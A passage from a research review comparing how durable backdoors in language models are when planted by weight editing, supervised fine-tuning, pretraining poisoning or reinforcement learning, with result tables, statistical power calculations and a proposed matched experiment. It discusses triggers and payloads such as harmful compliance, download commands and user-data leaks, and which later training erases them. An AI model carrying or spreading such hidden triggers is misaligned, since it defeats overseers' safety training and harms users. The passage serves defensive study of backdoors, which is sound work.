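These failures of insertion don't show whether an edited backdoor would persist through later training, because neither team fine-tuned the edited models afterwards. The BackdoorLLM team tested fine-tuning as a defence only on backdoors planted by SFT, where it cut the average ASR of a refusal payload from 84% to 38%. They left edited backdoors for future work because suitable defences had no public implementations.

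Retention would be a poor measure for such weak backdoors anyway. If clean training completely removed the film-review backdoor from Llama 3, the ASR would fall only from 60.7% to about 48%, the rate without the trigger. Retention would still be 0.79, close to the 0.89 for GPT-J's film-review backdoor, which was still working.

### Do edited facts survive?

There is more evidence on factual edits, and most of it suggests the opposite. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2026) tested 254 combinations of model, editing method, number of edits and later training. Two of the editing methods, MEMIT and AlphaEdit, are related to ROME. MEMIT, which BadEdit builds on, writes many facts at once and spreads them over several layers. AlphaEdit confines its changes to directions that the model's existing knowledge hardly uses.

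The later training used either commonsense questions or HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining several facts. These results are for commonsense training and show how often the model gave the edited answer on zsRE, a question-answering dataset.

| Method and model | Edits | Before | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 77.85% | 43.51% | 81.22% |
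| MEMIT, GPT-J | 100 | 99.07% | 88.79% | 97.95% |
| MEMIT, GPT-J | 10,000 | 96.63% | 66.52% | 89.38% |
| AlphaEdit, GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 93.13% | 54.52% | 24.74% |
| AlphaEdit, Llama 2 7B | 1,000 | 93.23% | 50.45% | 24.36% |

LoRA training removed nearly half of the successful AlphaEdit edits from Llama 2, and full fine-tuning removed about three-quarters. The loss usually grew with the number of edits. In GPT-J, LoRA training lowered MEMIT's edit success rate by about 10 percentage points with 100 edits and 30 with 10,000.

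In a few cases, as with MEMIT in GPT2-XL, fine-tuning improved the edits. Cheng and colleagues suggest that edits written together can interfere with one another, so erasing some lets others take effect, but they didn't test this directly. In one example, an edited model that should have named English as an actress's native language answered "United States" until it was fine-tuned.

In *On the Retention of Edited Knowledge in Fine-Tuned Language Models*, Wen and Zhang (2025) compared how well edited facts and facts the model already knew survived later training. They edited 50 facts in GPT2-XL, usually one at a time, and tracked 100 unedited ones. They then fine-tuned the model on web text, factual statements, film-review classification or general instructions. To keep the new data from contradicting the edits, they removed every text that contained a key word from the prompts or the true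 answers.

Fine-tuning still weakened the edited facts more than the known ones. Editing reduced the share of known facts that the model could produce from 100% to about 80%, but fine-tuning then barely changed that share. One edit made the model say that Apple had developed Windows Mobile 6.5. The probability of "Apple" was 99.2% after the edit, 29.7% after less than half a pass through the web text, and about 5% after a little over one pass.

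After the edit was erased, the model favoured "Intel" rather than its original answer, "Microsoft". Wen and Zhang found that such related terms usually replaced an erased edit. Cheng and colleagues saw the same thing in a model that answered "London" after an edit had changed its answer from "Paris" to "Philadelphia". A backdoored model that loses its payload therefore may not return to its original behaviour.

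A high starting probability evidently wasn't enough to preserve an edit. Wen and Zhang report that edited answers started with an average probability above 99% and answers the model already knew started at around 60%, yet the known answers lasted better. They suggest this is because pretraining teaches a fact through many phrasings and spreads it over many layers, while an edit relies on one phrasing and a few layers.

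### Why the edited backdoors might last longer

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. BadEdit used full fine-tuning on GPT2-XL and GPT-J, and the closest match among the factual experiments is MEMIT with full fine-tuning on the same two models. The MEMIT edits also survived well. With 1,000 edits or fewer, success never fell by more than about one percentage point, and in GPT2-XL it rose. The largest losses came from other combinations, such as those involving AlphaEdit or Llama 2, which nobody has tried with an edited backdoor.

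The rare trigger could also help. With plain gradient descent, one token of clean data changes the edited matrix by −η g kᵀ, where k is that token's key, g is the gradient of the loss at the matrix's output and η is the learning rate. The value that the matrix returns for the stored key k\* therefore changes by

−η g (k · k\*)

In the museum example, k\* is (1, 0). Training on a clean token with the key (0, 1) doesn't change the Louvre's value, because the inner product of that key and k\* is zero, but training on one with the key (1, 1) does. The key for a meaningless word that never occurs in the clean data may overlap little with ordinary keys. The key for Windows Mobile probably overlaps with those of many other products, even after Wen and Zhang's filtering, so training on unrelated text could change its value.

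This is a special case of the gradient explanation for the coding agents, and it is incomplete. Training can also change the layers that produce the key or use the value, and optimisers such as Adam rescale each weight's update, so the formula no longer holds exactly. AlphaEdit's changes were also often more fragile than MEMIT's, although the explanation suggests they should be durable because they use directions that ordinary text rarely uses. Cheng and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning can overwrite those directions freely because they don't affect its loss, but the same argument implies that nothing in particular would push fine-tuning to change them.

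BadEdit also plants backdoors with common words as triggers, but reports their ASR only at insertion. Fine-tuning those models on data that contains the words would be an easy way to test whether the backdoor survives only when its trigger is absent from later training data.

*Number of edits and format*

BadEdit uses 15 examples but writes only one association, so it avoids most of the interference between thousands of separate facts. Wen and Zhang also found that ten facts written together with MEMIT did not last as well as single facts written with ROME.

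Measured survival also depends on how researchers score an edit. An edit succeeds on zsRE only if the edited answer is the model's top choice, while on CounterFact, another set of facts, the edited answer only has to be more likely than the original. After LoRA training on GPT-J with 10,000 MEMIT edits, success fell by 30 points on zsRE but by less than 5 on CounterFact. The test for the film-review backdoor is similarly lenient, because the target label only has to be more likely than one other label. But the native-language backdoor survived almost perfectly even though its payload had to be the top choice, so lenient scoring can't fully explain why backdoors survive.

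In Wen and Zhang's experiments, ROME's edits faded the most under later training on web text, classification and general instructions, but unexpectedly lasted better than those of the other methods when the data was factual statements in the same format as the edits. Wen and Zhang suggest that ROME ties an edit to that format. The BadEdit team's clean reviews and news stories probably used the same prompt format as the edits, which might have helped those backdoors survive. For the other two tasks, the later training used Alpaca, which didn't match the tasks' format. One payload survived fully and the other lost about 13 points.

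*Which layers the later training changes*

Wen and Zhang found that edits lasted better when fine-tuning did not change the edited layer. When they trained only five neighbouring layers of GPT2-XL, the edits faded most when those layers were centred on the edited one. When they trained only the layers after the 40th, edited facts lasted as well as known ones.

Cheng and colleagues report that in Llama 2 with 1,000 AlphaEdit edits, edit success on CounterFact was 57.8% after training only the edited layers, 60.3% after training only the other layers, and 90.55% after training all layers. Training fewer layers therefore seemed to remove more edits. But the all-layer figure may be a mistake, because it and the corresponding 98% for 100 edits are identical to the paper's main results for GPT2-XL with DoRA, a variant of LoRA. The main results for Llama 2 with DoRA are 56.9% for 1,000 edits and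 61% for 100. Compared with those, training fewer layers removed no more edits than training all of them.

Layer choice can't explain why BadEdit's backdoors lasted, since the clean training changed every layer, including the edited ones.

*Model size*

Model size doesn't explain the difference either. Factual edits were more stable in GPT-J than in either the smaller GPT2-XL or the slightly larger Llama 2. But on reviews and news, GPT2-XL kept essentially all of the ASR of its edited backdoors, while GPT-J lost 11 to 15 points. None of these studies fine-tuned a model larger than GPT-J after editing in a backdoor, so it is unknown whether such a backdoor would persist in a current model.

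## What differs between the experiments besides the insertion method

Backdoors edited into GPT2-XL and GPT-J kept at least 85% of their attack success rate (ASR) through clean fine-tuning, while those planted in coding agents by SFT lost at least 80% of theirs. This does not show that editing plants more durable backdoors, because the two experiments also differed in their models, triggers, payloads, later training and definitions of success. Almost any other two studies differ in these ways too. The table compares the main cases, with a dash where a figure is missing or has no equivalent.

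| Route | Study and model size | Dose | Later training | ASR before → after | What counts as a success | Seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Zhan and colleagues, 7B | 2,345 pairs of examples | Clean SFT, then GRPO | 100% → 20% → 20% | Payload in 1 attempt | 1 |
| SFT | Boisvert and colleagues, 7B | — | GRPO | 99.7% → 99.6% | Agent leaks user data | — |
| SFT | Sanderson and colleagues, 1.7B | 90 of 24,500 examples | Clean DPO | Over 90% → 0% | Any compliant reply | — |
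| SFT, distilled reasoning | Llama 3.3, 70B | 136 million tokens | Pirate training, then normal speech | 100% → gone → back | Hostile sentence | 1 |
| Pretraining | Zhang and colleagues, up to 7B | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | SFT and DPO | — → up to 100% | Gibberish reply | — |
| Pretraining | Hu and colleagues, 4B, ordinary string | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | DPO, then GRPO | 92.0% → 91.3% → 92.7% | Payload in any of 32 attempts | 3 |
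| Pretraining | Hu and colleagues, 4B, rare string | 0.1% of 100 billion tokens | DPO, then GRPO | 13.1% → 13.8% → 10.5% | Payload in any of 32 attempts | 3 |
| Resumed pretraining | Souly and colleagues, 6.9B | — | 2,000 corrective examples | About 100% → almost 0% | Reply in German | — |
| Documents, then SFT | De la Fuente and Conmy, 32B | — | Generic SFT | 39% of the behaviour lost | Good conduct, no trigger | 1 |
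| RLVR | Guo and colleagues, 3B | 200 samples | CROW clean-up | 68.9% → 61.0% | Compliance in any of 8 attempts | — |
| Weight editing | *BadEdit*, 1.5B | 15 examples | Clean fine-tuning | 100% → 100% | Target label beats one other | — |

Results vary as much within one insertion method as between methods. After later training, the attack success rate ranges from 0% to 99.6% for backdoors planted by supervised fine-tuning and from almost zero to 100% for those planted during pretraining. Any ranking of the methods would depend mostly on which study represented each one.

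### Other reasons a backdoor might survive

The doses can't be compared directly because 90 training examples, 100 million tokens of documents and 15 examples for an edit are amounts of different things. Even equal doses can produce backdoors of different strengths, as the two from Hu and colleagues show.

Starting ASR is also a poor guide to a backdoor's strength. The strength scores that Zhan and colleagues report imply a typical payload probability above 99.99% in all three coding models, and at that level ASR no longer shows any difference. Yet after the same clean SFT, the weakest and strongest backdoors in their sweep were at 23% and 95%, a larger gap than many of those between routes.

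Later training also differs in how directly it opposes the payload. Pythia's German backdoor faded much faster under corrective examples than under ordinary text, though neither contained the trigger. Removal may depend on how closely the training data resembles a triggered input. In the study by Sanderson and colleagues, a triggered prompt is a harmful request plus one short sentence. Their DPO data contains many harmful requests, so it covers nearly everything in a triggered prompt except the trigger.

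The same training method can change a model by different amounts depending on how it is run. Hu and colleagues ran GRPO with a learning rate 40 times that of Zhan and colleagues, so it is unsurprising if one run slightly eroded a weak backdoor and the other didn't. Even the three coding models received different amounts of training. Each went through 150 steps of GRPO, but the 3B model trained on 8 tasks per step and the others on 32. That comes to 1,200 tasks for the 3B model, less than one pass through the pool of 1,600, and 4,800 for each of the larger ones.

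The experiments also differ in which weights training can change. Sanderson and colleagues let DPO change every weight, but used a LoRA for PPO and raised the learning rate by a factor of 16 to compensate. The clean-up that barely weakened the RLVR backdoor also trained only a LoRA, whereas the backdoors inserted by editing survived training that could change every weight.

The way an experiment counts successes can reverse a ranking of insertion methods. Zhan and colleagues generated one continuation per prompt, always taking the model's most likely next token. A payload with a 40% chance of appearing on every prompt could score 0% on that test and almost 100% on a test that requires at least one success in 32 sampled attempts. The definition of the payload also matters. The coding agents had to issue a properly formed command, while Sanderson and colleagues counted any affirmative reply,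 including "I'm here to help with that request", which gives the user nothing harmful.

A backdoor can remain in a model even when its ASR in the table is low. The pirate-trained Llama models are the only ones in the table that researchers then trained on something unrelated to see whether the backdoor would return, and it did. The German backdoor and the SFT backdoor that disappeared under DPO might also return after such training.

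Damage to the model can also be mistaken for removal of the backdoor. Sanderson and colleagues counted nonsensical replies as failed attacks, so a model that DPO had broken would score zero for attack success. They report no general benchmark that would rule this out, but a separate reward model scored the triggered replies about the same as a clean model's replies, which makes widespread nonsense unlikely.

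Finally, a model's score can depend on when it was tested and which grader was used. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, an apparent gap of 8.3 percentage points between two models shrank to 0.2 when de la Fuente and Conmy measured both in the same session. An earlier automated grader had also flagged about twice as many murder responses as it should have, and the error was larger for some models than for others. If scores can vary this much within one project, small differences between projects are weak evidence of a real difference.

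### The same preference data with opposite results

Of the contrasts in the table, the one for clean DPO seems to point most strongly to an effect of the insertion method. Clean DPO reduced an SFT-planted backdoor to zero in one study but left two pretraining backdoors essentially unchanged in another. Both studies took their preference pairs from Anthropic's public HH-RLHF dataset. One possible explanation is that pretraining plants a backdoor more deeply than SFT does.

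The difference in payload could explain the results equally well. In harmlessness data, the rejected response is typically the more harmful of the two and often complies with a harmful request. Complying with harmful requests was the payload in the study by Sanderson and colleagues, so DPO trained against it even though the training data didn't include the trigger. Hu and colleagues used a download command as the payload, which is unlikely to appear in conversations about harmlessness, so DPO had no examples of it to train against.

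Sorting the results by both route and payload makes the problem clearer:

| | Preference data oppose the payload | Preference data don't oppose it |
|---|---|---|
| Planted by SFT | Harmful compliance: 0% | Not tested with DPO |
| Planted in pretraining | Harmful compliance: no consistent difference from clean models | Download command: almost unchanged; gibberish: up to 100% |

The bottom row comes partly from Zhang and colleagues. Their results favour the payload explanation because the insertion route and later training were the same for every payload. But their compliance backdoor may have been weak from the start, and their models went through SFT as well as DPO.

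The most informative missing experiment would apply harmlessness DPO to a model with an SFT-planted download command. If the command survived, pretraining would not be needed to explain why such backdoors persist. The closest evidence is from *Sleeper Agents*, where SFT-planted backdoors that inserted vulnerable code survived safety training with PPO.

The amount of DPO could also explain the contrast. Hu and colleagues used a fifth of Sanderson and colleagues' learning rate and made only about 220 updates. At their higher learning rate, Sanderson and colleagues would have passed the same total (learning rate times number of updates) after 44 updates, or about 700 preference pairs. Hu and colleagues also set β, the constant that controls how strongly DPO ties a model to its starting point, twice as high. Their SFT data already included 15,096 preferred responses from the same collection,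 so their models had probably learned much of what DPO would have taught them. Even harmful compliance might have survived so little additional training.

Hu and colleagues could check this by repeating DPO from the same SFT models with the stronger settings. Their original DPO run took about 25 minutes on eight GPUs for their largest model. If the download command still survived, gentle training would no longer be a good explanation.

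The final success rates are also hard to compare because the experiments made different numbers of attempts per prompt. Zero successes on 250 prompts, with one reply each, is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.2%. If every prompt had that rate, 32 attempts would produce at least one success on 32% of prompts, which is higher than the 13.8% for the rare-string backdoor after DPO. The number of attempts could therefore explain the entire gap between 0% and 13.8%, but not the 91.3% for the ordinary string.

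### How much of a difference is chance

Even a fair comparison needs enough prompts. If a share p of n test prompts produce the payload, a standard 95% interval (Wilson's) for the true rate is

[ p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n² ) ] / (1 + z²/n), with z = 1.96

For 20 successes on 100 prompts, this gives (0.219 ± 0.081)/1.038, or 13% to 29%.

The 30B coding model's increase from 6% to 12% during GRPO could be due to chance. Both tests used the same 100 prompts. With separate sets of 100, the 95% interval for the change would run from a fall of 2 points to a rise of 14. Using the same prompts makes the comparison more sensitive, because only prompts whose outcome changed count. If six prompts gained the payload and none lost it, chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about 3% of the time, compared with 7% for seven gains and one loss. The published totals don't show how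 many prompts gained or lost the payload. Zhan and colleagues also made six such comparisons, across three models and two trigger positions, so one result at the 3% level would be weak evidence.

To plan a comparison between true rates p₁ and p₂, the approximate number of prompts needed for each model is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [ p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) ] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. Distinguishing a rate of 20% from one of 30% takes 7.84 × 0.37 / 0.01, or about 290 prompts per model. With 100 prompts per model, the chance of detecting that difference is about 38%.

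Testing on more prompts reduces sampling error but not the variation between training runs, which can be much larger. In Hu and colleagues' results, the final ASR of the rare-string backdoor in the 4B model averaged 10.5% over three seeds but ranged from 3.8% to 20.0%. The standard deviation between runs is about 8.5 points, of which sampling error contributes only about one point with 1,000 prompts per run.

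If s is the standard deviation between runs in percentage points, detecting a 10-point difference between two methods takes roughly 2 × 7.84 × s²/10² seeds per method. The answer depends heavily on the backdoor:

| Backdoor after GRPO | Range over 3 seeds | Standard deviation | Seeds needed per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, ordinary string | 87.9–96.7% | 4.5 points | 3 or 4 |
| 4B, rare string | 3.8–20.0% | 8.5 points | About 11 |
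| 1.7B, ordinary string | 24.4–83.5% | 30 points | About 140 |

A standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise, so these figures are only orders of magnitude. Most cases in the cross-study table have one run or no reported repeats, so they give no estimate of the variation between runs.

### A matched experiment

A better experiment would start from one model and plant the same behaviour with every insertion method. The behaviour should be harmless and something the model already does occasionally, so that reinforcement learning can reward it. Answering in a bulleted list would work. Researchers could demonstrate it in SFT examples, mark it as preferred in DPO pairs, reward it in GRPO, describe it in training documents, or try to edit it into the weights.

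Copies of each backdoored model would then go through several kinds of later training:

- SFT on ordinary answers
- DPO on preferences unrelated to formatting
- GRPO on tasks that a program can check
- SFT on answers in continuous prose
- DPO that prefers prose to lists

The last two oppose the payload without including the trigger. Crossing every route with every kind of training would fill the empty cell in the DPO comparison. It would also show whether opposition weakens some routes more than others. For SFT and pretraining, that is

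(A_SFT,unrelated − A_SFT,opposed) − (A_pre,unrelated − A_pre,opposed)

where A is the ASR after later training. A value near zero means that opposing the payload costs both backdoors about the same. This calculation uses four measured rates instead of two, so detecting a 10-point effect at similar rates takes about twice as many prompts per model, or 580.

Five routes, five kinds of later training and five seeds would require 25 insertion runs and 125 later runs. Each repeat should use new training data as well as a new random seed, because in Zhan and colleagues' experiments a different data split was enough to double the 7B model's ASR after clean SFT. That split allowed some overlap between datasets, but the insertion data shared only two complete trajectories with the clean SFT data and one with the test set, so exact copies can't account for much of the change.

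Researchers would need to run capability benchmarks at each stage. They would also need to put a model without a backdoor through the same training, because ordinary answers sometimes contain lists. If a backdoored model's ASR fell close to the rate for the model without a backdoor, they would then give the backdoored model a fixed amount of unrelated training and test regularly whether the backdoor returned.

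#### Equal strength or equal effort

The hardest choice is what to hold equal at insertion. One option is to train every backdoor until it produces the payload in, say, 80% of single sampled attempts, which is low enough to avoid a ceiling effect. An obvious difference in starting strength then couldn't explain any later difference in survival. But some insertion methods might need far more training than others to reach 80%, and that extra training could itself damage the model or affect survival.

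The other option is to give every insertion method the same amount of data or compute. This is more relevant to an attacker or researcher with a fixed budget. If SFT produces a much stronger backdoor than training on documents for the same effort, that is a real advantage, and matching backdoor strength would hide it. However, a preference pair, a reward and a page of text contain different kinds of information, so using equal numbers of them doesn't equalize effort. Matching compute would be no fairer to weight editing, which takes minutes.

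Matching the experiments on too many properties would also be a mistake. If one insertion method's backdoors last longer because they have better gradient compatibility with clean training, equalizing that compatibility would remove the effect being studied.

A good compromise is to use several doses for each insertion method and plot the attack success rate (ASR) after later training against the backdoor's strength before it. Where the methods' ranges of initial strength overlap, researchers can compare them at equal strength. The same runs also show how strong a backdoor each method produces at a given dose.

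Backdoors planted in pretraining don't fit easily into either approach, because their starting strength is hard to measure before the model has learned the chat format. Researchers could wait to match strength until SFT has taught the format, but the pretraining backdoor would then have been through one round of later training already. It would have lost whatever SFT removes easily, and a newly planted SFT backdoor would not. To make the comparison fair, researchers would have to plant the SFT backdoor in the base model too, and then put both models through the same clean SFT.

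The data is also hard to match between pretraining and SFT. In pretraining, poisoned documents are scattered through the corpus, so insertion and clean training happen together, and a large amount of clean text follows most of the poisoned documents. The same number of poisoned tokens would make up a far larger share of the SFT data and could easily damage the model.

Compute is another obstacle. Hu and colleagues needed 4.5 days on 16 GPUs to pretrain one 4B model, so five seeds would take 360 GPU-days before any later training. Resuming pretraining from an existing checkpoint with poison added, as Souly and colleagues did with Pythia, would take much less compute and let every insertion method start from the same weights. But it would test poison added late in pretraining, which may not last as long as poison spread throughout.
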